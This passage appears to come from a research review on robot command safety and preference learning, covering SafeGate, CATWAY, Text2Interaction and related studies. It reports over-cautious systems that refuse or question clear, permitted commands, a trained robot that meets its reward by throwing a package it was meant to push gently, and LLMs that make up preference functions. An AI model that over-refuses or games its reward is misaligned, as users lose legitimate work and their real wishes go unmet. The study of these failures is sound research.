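| 1 | The robot can't prevent a severe hazard | reject |
| 2 | Nobody knows whether the robot can prevent a severe hazard | ask |
| 3 | A hazard matches no template | ask for a new template |
| 4 | A critical fact is missing | ask |
| 5 | The model is unsure whether a hazard of the highest severity exists | ask |
| 6 | None of the above | authorise |

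Suppose every hazard of the bottle has a template, and the model has labelled them all as preventable with high confidence. The fourth rule is the first that applies, so SafeGate asks what is in the bottle and who it is for. The user replies that it is water for their father, who is awake. SafeGate repeats the analysis with these facts, reaches the last rule and authorises the command.

If the library had no template for giving someone a substance, the third rule would have stopped the command first, and an answer about the bottle's contents wouldn't help. Somebody would have to add a template, with the conditions that prevent the hazard, before the robot could fetch the bottle. A safety engineer could reasonably be expected to do this, but it is a lot to ask of an ordinary user who wants water.

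### From an authorised command to a contract

For an authorised command, SafeGate fills in the blanks in the matching templates and combines their conditions into a contract. The contract contains three kinds of condition, shown here with examples for the bottle:

- An invariant must hold in every state. The bottle stays closed while the robot carries it.
- A guard must hold just before a particular action. The father is awake when the robot hands him the bottle.
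- An abort condition describes a danger that must never occur. A child is within reach of the bottle.

When SafeGate checks a plan, an abort condition works like a negated invariant. Once the robot is moving, the monitor tests abort conditions before and after each action, but tests invariants only after it.

The planner receives the contract as written instructions, but it may not follow them, so SafeGate checks the plan by symbolic execution, predicting the state of the world after each step before the robot moves. The predictions include which doors are open and which appliances are on. For a plan with actions a₁ to a_L and predicted states s₀ to s_L, the check requires that

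- every invariant is true in every state s₀, …, s_L;
- every guard for action aᵢ is true in the state before it, sᵢ₋₁;
- every abort condition is false in every state.

Suppose the contract also has an invariant that the fridge is closed whenever the robot is outside the kitchen. The planner proposes to go to the fridge, open it, take the bottle, go to the bedroom and hand the bottle over. After the fourth action, the predicted state has the robot in the bedroom and the fridge open, so the plan fails. The check reports the action and the condition it broke, and the planner can add a step to close the fridge. If the plan still fails after a set number of repairs, SafeGate rejects the command.

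The rules and the check are fixed, but they work on labels from a language model. If the model labels the contents of the bottle as not a critical fact, the fourth rule doesn't apply and the robot may set off. RoboGuard has a similar weakness. In both systems, the logic reliably enforces the rules it is given, and the dangers that get through are mostly those the language model missed or misjudged.

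### Testing SafeGate's result

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on their benchmark of 230 commands. They compared it with RoboGuard, with GPT-4o instructed to authorise, ask or reject, and with SELP, a system that translates the command into logical constraints and requires the planner to follow them. SELP and RoboGuard had no option to ask.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands it asked about |
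|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26% | – |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39% | – |

SafeGate was the only system that accepted more than 90% of the safe commands and none of the unsafe ones. But there are several reasons to be careful with this result.

The same researchers built the benchmark and wrote the first templates, so the dangers they considered for one probably influenced the other. Households will also present dangers that are in neither. Even for commands like the 100 unsafe ones, refusing all 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of accepting unsafe commands of up to about 3%.

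The comparison may also be unfair to RoboGuard and SELP. Both were designed to check or constrain plans, but this benchmark tested whether they would accept or refuse commands. RoboGuard's rule-writing model isn't supposed to receive the command at all. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands, but that doesn't mean it would have allowed 39% of the resulting plans.

SafeGate also didn't do well on ambiguous commands, for which the benchmark's correct response was to ask for clarification. The percentages imply that there were 46 of these commands. SafeGate asked for clarification on 13 and GPT-4o on 42. Obi and colleagues argue that SafeGate can resolve some ambiguous commands by reasoning, though they also say that this part needs more work. Their results don't show how many of the other 33 commands SafeGate authorised and how many it rejected. The difference matters because authorising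 an ambiguous command could be dangerous, for example if it involves an unlabelled bottle. GPT-4o's higher figure is less impressive because it also asked for clarification on 48% of the safe commands.

The researchers also ran 30 scenarios in a household simulator. SafeGate blocked all 30, while RoboGuard authorised 28. In ten of the scenarios, the danger came from missing information, and SELP authorised all ten. This supports the idea that constraints taken from a command can't cover what the command leaves out. But all 30 scenarios were hazardous, so a robot that refused everything would have done as well as SafeGate. The paper also describes what happened in tests on a real robot but gives no success rates for them.

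No outside group seems to have tested SafeGate, but *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested a simpler, similar method. It asks a language model whether an instruction is unsafe, then whether it is impossible, then whether it is ambiguous, and the first "yes" settles the decision. Across six model set-ups, it carried out five unsafe instructions in 852 decisions, and its mistakes were more serious on average than those of Derner's own method. It had no hazard table or templates, so these results are little evidence of how SafeGate would perform. They do suggest that asking the questions in a sensible order isn't enough.

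### When is a question worth asking?

A robot that never asks will sometimes hand over the wrong bottle, and one that always asks is a nuisance. Derner derives the balance from the cost of each kind of mistake. He sorts instructions into four kinds and gives every response a cost:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
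| refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers express priorities, and an operator can change them. His system, CATWAY, estimates how likely the instruction is to be of each kind and picks the response with the lowest expected cost. Say it gives the bottle command an 80% chance of being clear, 15% of being ambiguous and 5% of being unsafe. Then the expected costs are

- carry out: 0.15 × 5 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.75;
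- ask: 0.80 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.90;
- refuse: 0.80 × 4 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.65.

So the robot should ask. In general, with these costs, it should carry out an instruction only if

p(clear) > 5 p(ambiguous) + 2 p(impossible) + 18 p(unsafe).

The large weight on "unsafe" makes the robot cautious. If an instruction could be either clear or unsafe, the robot must be about 95% sure it is clear before acting.

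This table treats a question as the end of the matter, but the reply can be wrong, or the robot can misjudge it. Derner therefore also works out when asking pays over the whole exchange. Let q be the cost of a question, and κ(c) the expected cost of the robot's final decision, after the reply, for an instruction of kind c. Asking is the best choice when

q + Σ p(c) κ(c) < min(cost of carrying out now, cost of refusing now).

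If every question costs 1, asking about the bottle pays as long as mistakes after the reply cost less than 0.75 on average.

The wording of the question affects how often such mistakes happen. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, point out that hard questions can lead to wrong or uncertain answers, and then to more questions. Their robot asks about the visible feature, such as colour or shape, that best separates the candidate objects. "The green bottle or the clear one?" is easier to answer than a question about the bottle's position on the shelf. The answer identifies the bottle the user means, but doesn't establish whether its contents are safe.

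Derner fitted CATWAY's estimates to 432 household instructions and tested the method with three small language models. CATWAY carried out none of the 142 unsafe test instructions with any of the models. But it carried out only 72% of the clear household instructions straight away, compared with 92% when Derner simply asked the models to choose a response. Each decision took eleven calls to a model instead of one, and no robot moved in any of the tests.

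In another test too, a more cautious system did worse on some clear commands. Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, gave each navigation command separate scores for ambiguity, references to things that don't exist, and contradictions with the map. Fixed thresholds on these scores determined whether the robot went, asked for clarification or refused. The system recognised 87.8% of ambiguous commands, such as "go to the chair" in a home with several chairs, compared with 78% for the best planner without these scores. But on clear commands with several stops, it produced the right plan only 42.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for that planner, partly because it asked about or refused commands that were fine.

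*AmbiK* (2025), a collection of ambiguous kitchen tasks, sorts missing information into matters of preference, common sense and safety. A robot should always ask about preferences, because it can't work out what someone likes. It shouldn't ask whether to wash the vegetables for a salad, because most people would expect it to know. The researchers also want it to limit its safety questions, but they are more tolerant of obvious ones because a wrong guess can hurt someone.

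*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that a robot that asks for help only when it is uncertain would miss some dangers, and that too many requests can overwhelm the people who answer them. A robot may be certain that "the bottle" means the only bottle in the fridge and "the person" means the only person in the bedroom. If the bottle contains beer and the person is a child, the robot should refuse, even though the command is not ambiguous.

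### What a confirmation can catch

A clarification fills in a missing fact, while a confirmation shows the person what the robot is about to do and waits for approval. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze et al., 2026) distinguishes the two in a scheme for voice commands in cars. The car asks for clarification if a command is ambiguous or lacks information it needs to act safely. It asks for confirmation if the command may be acceptable but has consequences for safety, access or privacy. For example, a command telling a robot to unlock the front door is clear, but asking for confirmation still seems sensible.

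*A Conversational Framework for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation with Distributed Generative AI models* (Ghasemzadeh Kakroudi and Pieters, 2026) describes a robot arm that picks up, places and hands over dice. A person must approve every movement before the arm makes it. A screen shows the action the system has inferred, marks the target on the camera image, and gives the target's position in the robot's coordinates.

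With the best pair of models, the robot completed all 45 test runs. The researchers also show a case where the dice overlapped and the vision model picked the wrong target with high confidence. A robot that asked only when it was unsure would have gone ahead, but a person looking at the screen can see that the mark is on the wrong die. The experiments counted completed tasks but didn't measure how often people notice such mistakes.

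People may notice fewer mistakes if they have to approve everything. *When Should Users Check?*, a 2025 study of software agents that carry out long tasks on a computer, found that people wanted checkpoints along the way, not just at the end. But one participant would rather have done the job alone than check every step, and people were content with fewer checkpoints when the agent was accurate. Robots differ from software agents in that they can make physical mistakes that can't be undone, such as spilling a drink, so it makes sense to ask for confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse, even when the robot is usually right.

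A person asked to confirm a command can only catch problems that the confirmation shows. The screen in the dice experiments showed the action and the target but not the arm's path, so the person couldn't tell whether the arm would pass too close to someone. For the bottle, a similar screen would mark the right bottle and the right bedroom, and the person who gave the order would probably approve. To reveal the danger, the screen would have to show, for example, that the bottle has no label and the person in the bedroom is a child. The person who approves may also be in another room, and the person at risk has no say.

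Approval shouldn't make an unsafe command acceptable either. In Derner's tests, whenever the system asked about an unsafe instruction, a scripted person replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." CATWAY never carried out an unsafe instruction after this reply, but it received the reply only three times because it refused 849 of 852 times without asking. A version that makes two model calls instead of eleven carried out one unsafe household instruction after the person insisted.

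## Turning wishes into scores and controller settings

A robot can usually carry out a safe command in many ways, and the person may like some of them much better than others. When handing over a screwdriver, for example, the robot can vary how it grips the tool and holds it out. To account for a wish like "make sure the handle is pointing towards me", the software has to compare the options and weigh how much the person would like each one against the risk that it fails.

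Thumm and colleagues built Text2Interaction to do this from a single instruction, without first collecting user feedback. It builds on *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), a planner in which an LLM proposed a sequence of actions and the software then estimated whether the robot could physically carry it out. *Text2Motion* didn't consider how the person would like the robot to move.

### One instruction, three outputs

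The LLM receives the instruction, a description of the objects and how they are arranged, a list of primitives, and some worked examples. It returns a sequence of primitives and, for each one, a preference function in Python and a safety controller with its settings.

The primitives still need numbers, such as the position of the grasp. A planner, rather than the LLM, chooses these using the cross-entropy method. It samples many sets of numbers, scores each set with the rules the LLM wrote, samples again near the best ones, and repeats. In the researchers' tests, a query to the LLM, a version of GPT-4, took 29 seconds on average.

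### The chance that the person is satisfied

Thumm and colleagues count the person as satisfied only if the robot can carry out every step and the plan also fits the person's wishes about task, motion and control. The probability of all this together is

P(satisfied) = P(feasible) × P(task | feasible) × P(control | feasible, task) × P(motion | feasible, task, control).

The vertical bar means "given that". This equation is always true because it only splits a joint probability into parts. The researchers need several assumptions to calculate those parts.

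1. Whether the sequence of primitives suits the person doesn't depend on the grasp positions or the controller, and whether the controller suits them doesn't depend on the grasp positions.
2. The LLM's sequence and controllers have some chance of suiting the person. The planner can't change either of them, so their probabilities become constants, c_task and c_control, which are above zero.
3. The current state contains everything about the past that matters for the next step. Once the states and actions are known, the successes of the steps are then independent, and their probabilities multiply.
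4. The controller hardly affects whether an action works.
5. Whether the motion in one step suits the person doesn't depend on later steps.
6. One predicted next state can stand in for the average over all the states that might follow.
7. The preference function gives the true probability that the person would approve of the action.

The planner then looks for the numbers that maximise

c_task × c_control × F₁Q₁ × F₂Q₂ × … × F_H Q_H,

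where H is the number of steps. Q is the estimated probability that an action works, and F is the preference function's score for it. The constants are the same for every set of numbers, so they don't affect which one wins.

The Q values come from *STAP* (Agia, Migimatsu and colleagues, 2022), which developed a method for chaining separately learned skills. The robot practises each primitive by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward of an action equals its probability of success. A learned model predicts the state after each action, which lets the planner estimate Q for later steps. In one example, the robot has to pull a block closer with a hook, and a bad grip on the hook leaves the block out of reach. Picking up the hook with that grip may still have a high Q, but pulling the block will have a low one, which lowers the product.

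Some of the seven assumptions fail for ordinary requests. "Leave room for the plates" breaks the fifth, because the right place for the first dish depends on what the robot puts down afterwards. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that such long-range dependencies can occur. The fourth assumption held in their experiments because the controller settings mainly changed the robot's speed, not its path. It could fail with a very soft controller, which might be unable to push a tight plug into a socket.

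The seventh seems the boldest. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so they can be read as probabilities, but the method doesn't check them against how often people approve. They also depend on the examples in the prompt. Given the screwdriver handover as an example, the LLM wrote a reasonable function for handing over an ice cream, but not for folding a piece of paper into a square. In unfamiliar cases, LLMs tended to make something up instead of returning an empty function.

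### Left of the blue box

The LLM builds preference functions from supplied parts. One part predicts the state after an action, and another looks up where an object is and which way it faces. Others measure distances or rotations, or check whether something points in a given direction. The rest turn a measurement into a score that jumps at a threshold, changes linearly between two values, or follows a smooth curve.

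For the instruction "Place the object left of the blue box", the function works as follows:

1. Look up the position of the blue box.
2. Predict where the object will be after the robot has placed it.
3. Measure how far to the left of the box that is.
4. Return 0 at 0 cm or less and 1 at 10 cm or more, rising in a straight line in between.

A spot 6 cm to the left therefore scores 0.6. The instruction contains no distances, so the 10 cm is the LLM's guess, much like the half metre in a translation of "not too close". The function measures only leftward distance, so a spot 10 cm to the left and half a metre nearer the viewer scores a perfect 1, though few people would call it left of the box.

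A second condition can fix this. The supplied parts include rules for combining two scores:

- AND(p₁, p₂) = p₁p₂
- OR(p₁, p₂) = p₁p₂ + p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)

If the spot scores 0.6 for being on the left and 0.5 for being close to the box, AND gives 0.3 and OR gives 0.8. Both rules assume the conditions are independent. An LLM could easily violate that assumption by splitting one wish into two conditions, such as "the handle points towards the person" and "the handle is easy to grab". If both depend on the same angle and both score 0.8, AND gives 0.64, and the planner rates a fairly good handover as mediocre.

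### Multiplying or adding

Many earlier systems add up rewards for doing the task and for pleasing the person. A two-step plan, picking up the screwdriver and handing it over, shows the difference. The three plans are based on an illustration by Thumm and colleagues, but the numbers here are invented.

- Plan 1 grips the handle. It nearly always works, but the person has to take the shaft.
- Plan 2 grips the very end of the tip. The whole handle is free, but the grasp usually fails.
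- Plan 3 grips the shaft, which works fairly well and leaves most of the handle free.

| Plan | Q, steps 1 and 2 | F, steps 1 and 2 | Product of Q | Sum of Q and F | Product of Q and F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.1, 0.1 | **0.903** | 2.10 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 0.1, 0.95 | 1, 1 | 0.095 | **3.05** | 0.095 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.640 | 3.00 | **0.314** |

A planner that considers only feasibility picks plan 1. One that adds the scores picks plan 2, because two perfect preference scores make up for a grasp that fails nine times out of ten. One that multiplies them picks plan 3. Agia and colleagues give a similar argument for longer plans. A plan with nine steps with a Q of 1 and one with a Q of 0 has a total of 9, and so does a plan with ten steps with a Q of 0.9. The first plan is certain to fail, while the second has about a 35% chance of success.

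With these numbers, adding also gives the right answer, plan 3, if the weight on F is between 0.25 and about 0.91. But somebody has to find that weight, and it may not suit the next task. Thumm and colleagues present the product as a way to avoid having to balance the weights, and in their simulated tests it produced more preferable behaviour than the sum.

Multiplying the scores still trades the preference off against Q, but the balance now depends on the shape of the preference function. Suppose the robot can place the object 4 cm to the left of the box with a Q of 0.9, or 9 cm to the left with a Q of 0.5. With the function above, the products are 0.36 and 0.45, so the robot takes the riskier spot. If the LLM had written 5 cm instead of 10, the products would be 0.72 and 0.50, and the robot would take the safer one.

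### When no plan scores above zero

Sometimes the LLM's sequence of primitives can't work. Say a book covers the shaft of the screwdriver, and the LLM proposes to pick up the screwdriver and hand it over. The robot can't reach the shaft, and the preference function gives 0 to any grasp on the handle. Even the best numbers then give a product of zero, and Text2Interaction concludes that something is wrong with the sequence. It switches to planning a single step:

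1. The LLM proposes several candidates for the next primitive, such as picking up the book.
2. For each candidate, it writes one preference function and selects one set of controller settings. Trying every combination of primitive and controller would take too long.
3. The planner scores each candidate by multiplying F, Q, the constant for the controller, and a measure of how likely the language model considers that primitive as the next step.
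4. The system adds the best candidate to the plan, predicts the resulting state, and goes back to planning the whole sequence from there.

Lin and colleagues found that planning a whole sequence and planning step by step suit different problems. In some of their tasks, the scene description didn't reveal that the robot would need a hook to reach an object. Planning whole sequences failed to find a plan for these tasks 80% of the time. Planning step by step found one over 90% of the time, but only 40% to 60% of its attempts succeeded. On simpler tasks, planning whole sequences did at least as well, partly because the planner could choose among several of them.

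A weakness of Text2Interaction is that it switches only when the product is exactly zero. Plan 1 in the table has a product of 0.009, so if it were the only plan available, the robot would carry it out and offer the person the shaft, without looking for a better sequence. Learned estimates like Q and scores from the smooth curve are rarely exactly zero, so the switch probably depends mostly on preference functions with a hard cut-off.

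A minimum score for the whole plan would help, but it isn't obvious where to set it. If a plan has ten steps, each with an F and a Q of 0.9, multiplying them all gives only 0.12, although every step is fine. A minimum for each step would avoid this problem.

Lin and colleagues' planner switches under a different condition. The LLM first writes down what the finished task should look like, and the planner changes to single steps if no proposed sequence is predicted to get there. It also rejects a sequence if several separately trained estimates of Q disagree too much, because these estimates can be misleadingly high in unfamiliar situations, such as placing a dish when the gripper is empty. This planner has no minimum probability of success either.

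### When a rule becomes a score

Thumm and colleagues describe two ways their system could respond to a user who doesn't want the tip of the screwdriver to hit them.

The system could choose a restrictive controller that stops the arm before it collides with the person. The preference function could then leave out the tip's direction, so the tip might point at the person for most of the handover and turn away only at the end. That may be unpleasant to watch, but the controller protects the person regardless of the plan's score.

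It could also choose a more permissive controller and have the preference function reward handovers in which the tip points away. This turns a constraint into a preference. Suppose one handover keeps the tip well away and has an F of 0.95 but a Q of only 0.5, while a less careful one has an F of 0.6 and a Q of 0.9. The products of F and Q are 0.475 and 0.54, so the robot picks the less careful handover. The user wanted the robot never to hit them with the tip, but this choice makes that more likely in exchange for a better chance of completing the handover.

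A threshold would be stricter, because if F is 0 whenever the tip points towards the person, no value of Q can make the plan acceptable. The score still depends on a prediction, which can be wrong. The researchers suggest that the tip should face away throughout the motion, but the supplied parts describe only the states before and after an action. A function built from them would not detect a tip that sweeps past the person's wrist halfway through.

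The LLM decides whether an instruction becomes a preference function or controller settings, so the user can't tell from the instruction which it will be. It would be safer to send every constraint to the controller or a formal check and use preference functions only for real preferences. For "Put the vase on the desk carefully!", either is reasonable. The preference function can reward a small angle between the vase's base and the desk, or the controller can make the arm slow and soft.

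Thumm and colleagues limit the LLM to ready-made controller settings. In *OmniVIC* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model (VLM), which processes images as well as text, instead uses records of similar earlier tasks to generate the numbers that determine how the arm responds to contact. Readings from force sensors then help keep the contact forces within safe limits. This method can adapt to situations that no ready-made settings cover, but its safety depends more on the force limits.

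### Learning a wish from comparisons

Robots can also learn what people like by showing them two motions and asking which is better. The usual way to turn the answers into scores is the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two motions, the probability that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

If options A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the person's answers as closely as possible. People don't have to put their wishes into words, which helps when those wishes are hard to describe. Thumm and colleagues object that such methods either learn only simple linear scores or need thousands of answers.

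People can also find it hard to say which of two motions is better overall, for example when one is faster and the other safer. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, let people name the qualities they care about, such as speed or carefulness, and compare the motions on each one separately. One model learns to score a motion for any quality described in words, and the robot then learns to act on all the scores without merging them. Across four real and two simulated tasks, this method did 38 percentage points better than methods that learned from overall comparisons or from success alone. Users could also change the robot's priorities without retraining it.

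Like Thumm and colleagues, Torne and colleagues are wary of weighted sums, because a robot can more easily exploit flaws in a single combined score. But their method also treats safety as just one of the qualities to score. A robot that has learned to score well on safety may behave more safely, but the score can't guarantee that it never acts unsafely.

A robot can learn a wish with fewer questions if it already has some idea of what the person wants. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot picks a feature that its current reward leaves unclear, explains in words that it is asking about that feature, and then asks people to compare motions that differ in it. The researchers showed the motions in simulation because arbitrary motions on a real robot would be unsafe without a safety filter, and with a filter people would see only acceptable behaviour.

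A VLM can make the comparisons instead of a person. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) covers both approaches and points out that the learned score reflects whichever criterion decided the comparisons. If a VLM made them, the robot learns what the VLM rates highly, which may differ from what the user likes.

### Rewards and ratings from a model

In Eureka, a system from 2023, an LLM writes several versions of a reward function as code. Eureka trains a simulated robot with each version, and the LLM improves the best one using statistics from the training. The code is easy to read and quick to run, much like a preference function, but the robot has to learn its behaviour again for each new reward.

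*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows how a robot trained with such a reward can complete the task without fulfilling the wish. The researchers wanted a humanoid robot to push a package gently to a target, but with Eureka's reward, the robot threw it there. The statistics didn't reveal the problem because they didn't show how the package had reached the target.

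Their own system splits the instruction into subtasks, then uses a VLM to describe what went wrong in videos of the result and revise the reward. With its reward, the robot pushed the package as intended. The reward is still a weighted sum with one term for each subtask, but the model can adjust the weights based on the videos. This takes a lot of training. For each tabletop task, the system ran five rounds and trained a robot on each of four candidate rewards per round. The researchers also used another model, GPT-4.1, to rate how well the behaviour matched the instruction, so the result partly depends on its ratings.

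Written rewards and comparisons can also be combined. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes an extension of Eureka in which programs written by an LLM compare pieces of behaviour, and the software adjusts the numbers in each reward to fit these comparisons. The same approach could improve the function for the blue box by keeping the code and replacing the guess of 10 cm with a value fitted to a few answers from the user.

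Another option is to skip the code and ask a VLM to rate the paths directly. In *Evaluating VLMs' Spatial Reasoning Over Robot Motion*, Wu, Zhang and Brandão (2026) drew several possible paths on one image and asked VLMs which best matched a wish, such as staying away from the window. The best model, Qwen2.5-VL, was right 71.4% of the time for robots moving through rooms and 65.5% for robot arms. These models are no longer current, so newer ones may do better.

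Accuracy fell when the model rated each path in a separate image. Wu and colleagues suspect the model didn't apply the same standard each time. A preference function avoids this problem by measuring every candidate path the same way. The models also often failed to recognise the shortest path, which ordinary planning software finds easily.

The most direct approach is to give the wish to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and text into robot movements without a separate planner. In *LIBERO-PeRM*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested six of these models in simulation. They scored each run 0, ¼, ¾ or 1 for how well it met the wish, and gave it 0 if the task failed. As with Text2Interaction's product, meeting the wish can't make up for failing the task.

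The strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of the tasks that came with a wish about how the robot should move, but scored 24.4% for meeting the wish. Training on demonstrations raised that score to 85.4%, but the trained model scored 43.4% when the objects were arranged in ways it hadn't seen.

These models also had trouble with conflicts. When a wish was incompatible with the task, the trained model did the task in 33.3% of runs, followed the wish in 29.2%, and did neither in 37.5%. In Text2Interaction, such a conflict should at least show up as a low product, which other software could detect before the robot moves.

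### Keeping wishes separate from rules

Planning software can also treat wishes as soft constraints, which a plan should satisfy but may break with a penalty. In *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024) distinguish these from hard constraints, which are part of the goal that every plan must reach. Their soft constraints for a table-setting robot cover whether it leaves the cupboards open or closed, how many it opens, and the order in which it does the subtasks.

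The robot learns these wishes from choices between pairs of plans, though the researchers tested this only with simulated users. If a person prefers the plan that closes the cupboards and serves the snacks first, the choice doesn't show which of the two they liked, so the learning program keeps a probability for each possible explanation. Wishes can also conflict, as when someone wants the cupboards closed but also wants the robot to touch them as little as possible. Narcomey and colleagues treat all wishes as equally important, so their robot doesn't learn which matters more to the person.

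This separation protects the hard constraints, but like LTL, it works best for wishes that are either met or not, whereas the wish about the handle can be met to different degrees.

Signal temporal logic can measure by how much a motion meets a rule, and Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, use this to learn wishes without weakening the rules. They multiply each part of a formula by a positive weight and learn the weights from people's comparisons. If two conditions must both hold, with margins r₁ and r₂, the score is

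min(w₁r₁, w₂r₂).

A broken condition has a negative margin, which stays negative under any positive weight. The table shows two margins for each of three invented motions, one for distance to a person and one for staying below a speed limit.

| Motion | Distance margin | Speed margin | Score with weights 1 and 1 | Score with weights 4 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | **0.4** |
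| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | **0.2** | 0.2 |
| C | −0.05 | 0.8 | −0.05 | −0.2 |

B scores highest with equal weights, as it stays further away. A scores highest with the second pair of weights. It comes closer than B but moves more slowly, so it would suit someone who minds speed more than closeness. C comes too close and scores below the other two whatever the weights are, even if the person said they liked it best.

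Ordinary methods for learning from comparisons don't have this protection. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), an earlier study of the same approach for self-driving cars, found that they usually led to unsafe choices. The 2025 version also finds the weights that agree with as many of the person's comparisons as possible, while the earlier search could return weights that agreed with fewer.

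The protection covers only what the formula contains. If nobody has written a condition about the tip of the screwdriver, a motion that points the tip at the person can still get the highest score. The weights can't express new wishes, because they only change the importance of existing conditions. To learn that someone wants the handle towards them, the system needs a formula that includes the handle. Text2Interaction, by contrast, can write a new preference function as soon as the person asks.

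## What people preferred, and how well robots matched it

A preference function's score is only a guess at what a person will like. To check it, researchers have people work with the robot and question them afterward, time the work, or record how their bodies react.

### Measuring what people think of a robot

Most studies use questionnaires in which participants rate statements about the robot on a five- or seven-point scale. Thumm and colleagues took their questions from Hoffman's *Evaluating Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019). Fluency is how well team members coordinate their actions. HRI Scale Database's *Fluency in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), an expert review of the questionnaire, notes that Hoffman reported its reliability and validity but didn't test its factor structure, meaning whether answers to questions about the same quality tend to vary together.

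Researchers can also measure fluency by timing the interaction, for example by recording how long the person or the robot stands idle and how quickly one responds to the other. These timings don't always match people's opinions. In *Analyzing the Fluency of Human-Robot Interactions*, researchers showed people videos that varied in how the human and the robot timed their actions, but most subjective measures of fluency didn't differ between the videos.

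Researchers need separate questions to measure perceived safety. *Safe Spot* averaged participants' ratings of eight aspects of how safe they felt. Such questionnaires must be short to avoid disrupting the interaction. *Human Stress Response and Perceived Safety during Encounters with Quadruped Robots* (2024) therefore used wrist and chest sensors to record heart and skin signals, which can track stress while the robot is still nearby.

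*Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) reports how 111 people rated a robot at different speeds and distances. Neither ratings nor body signals measure physical safety, because people can feel safe beside a robot that is about to hit them.

### Eighteen people and one screwdriver

Thumm and colleagues tested Text2Interaction on 18 people, 16 of whom had experience in robotics. In each stage of the study, a real robot arm picked up a screwdriver from a desk and handed it over several times.

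In the first stage, the researchers demonstrated three controller settings, called beginner, intermediate and expert, each faster and more reactive than the last. Participants chose the one they wanted to work with. In the next two stages, they tried a baseline, Text2Motion, which plans only for success, and a predefined version of Text2Interaction, which followed the researchers' own instruction about the handle. In the fourth stage, participants gave their own instructions, and Text2Interaction wrote new preference functions for them.

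Of the 18 participants, 17 (94%) preferred the predefined version to the baseline. Fifteen (83%) agreed that Text2Interaction took their preferences into account, and the same number found it easy to tell the robot what they wanted. Twelve (67%) preferred the robot's behaviour under their own instruction to the predefined version.

After each of the last three stages, participants also answered five questions on five-point scales. The researchers compared the answers with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes each person's change in rating between two versions, ranks these changes by size, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. The p-value is the probability of a gap between these totals at least as large as the one observed if the versions were equal. The table shows where Thumm and colleagues reported an improvement over the baseline.

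| The robot seemed more … | Predefined version | Own instruction |
|---|---|---|
| intelligent | p ≤ 0.005 | none reported |
| cooperative | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.005 |
| comfortable to work with | p ≤ 0.025 | p ≤ 0.025 |
| aware of the person's goals | p ≤ 0.01 | p ≤ 0.025 |
| trustworthy | p ≤ 0.05 | none reported |

With ten comparisons, one or two could look significant by chance. A strict correction would require p ≤ 0.005, which only two results are certain to meet. The result for trust is the weakest.

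The preference for the predefined version is hard to explain by chance. If participants had chosen by coin toss, 17 or more of the 18 would have picked it in about one of every 14,000 studies. But the baseline was not designed to offer the handle. Participants might have liked a handle-first handover just as much if an engineer had programmed it without a language model.

The evidence that people's own words add anything comes from comparing the last two versions, and it is much weaker. If all 18 participants had chosen by coin toss, 12 or more would have picked their own instruction about 12% of the time. The stage with their own instructions also came last, when participants had had the most practice with the handover.

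Half of the participants chose the intermediate controller setting and half chose expert. Nobody chose beginner, which isn't surprising since nearly everyone had worked with robots before. People new to robots might choose differently, and might also find it harder to phrase an instruction the system can use.

Because the researchers reported opinions, not distances, forces or near misses, the study doesn't show that language made the handover physically safer. The participants also picked the controller settings themselves, so the study didn't test whether an LLM would pick suitable ones.

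### Do the functions match the instruction?

Thumm and colleagues also tested the preference functions in simulation, on 15 tasks that involved rearranging objects. For each task, they fixed the sequence of primitives and the controller settings in advance, and wrote their own preference functions as the standard. They ran three trials per task, each time giving the LLM three random examples from the other 14 tasks. They ran each trial 100 times from random starting positions.

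They compared four planners:

- one that used the researchers' own functions;
- Text2Motion, the baseline from the user study;
- one that added the chance of success to the preference scores;
- Text2Interaction, which multiplied them.

The LLM wrote functions that ran without errors in all 45 trials. Text2Interaction completed the tasks about as often as, or more often than, Text2Motion and the adding planner, and scored significantly higher than both on preference.

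It did worst on vague wishes, such as placing an object "as far left of the table as possible". One function might give full marks anywhere near the left edge, while another might take off points for every centimetre away from it. Both are reasonable, but the second would score badly against a standard that used the first. The test therefore measures how closely the LLM's interpretation of a wish matches the researchers', and a user might disagree with both.

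The LLM was gpt-4-0125-preview, from early 2024. It took 29 seconds per query, which may be acceptable before a long job but is far too slow for someone who wants the arm to change course while it is moving.

### Later handovers

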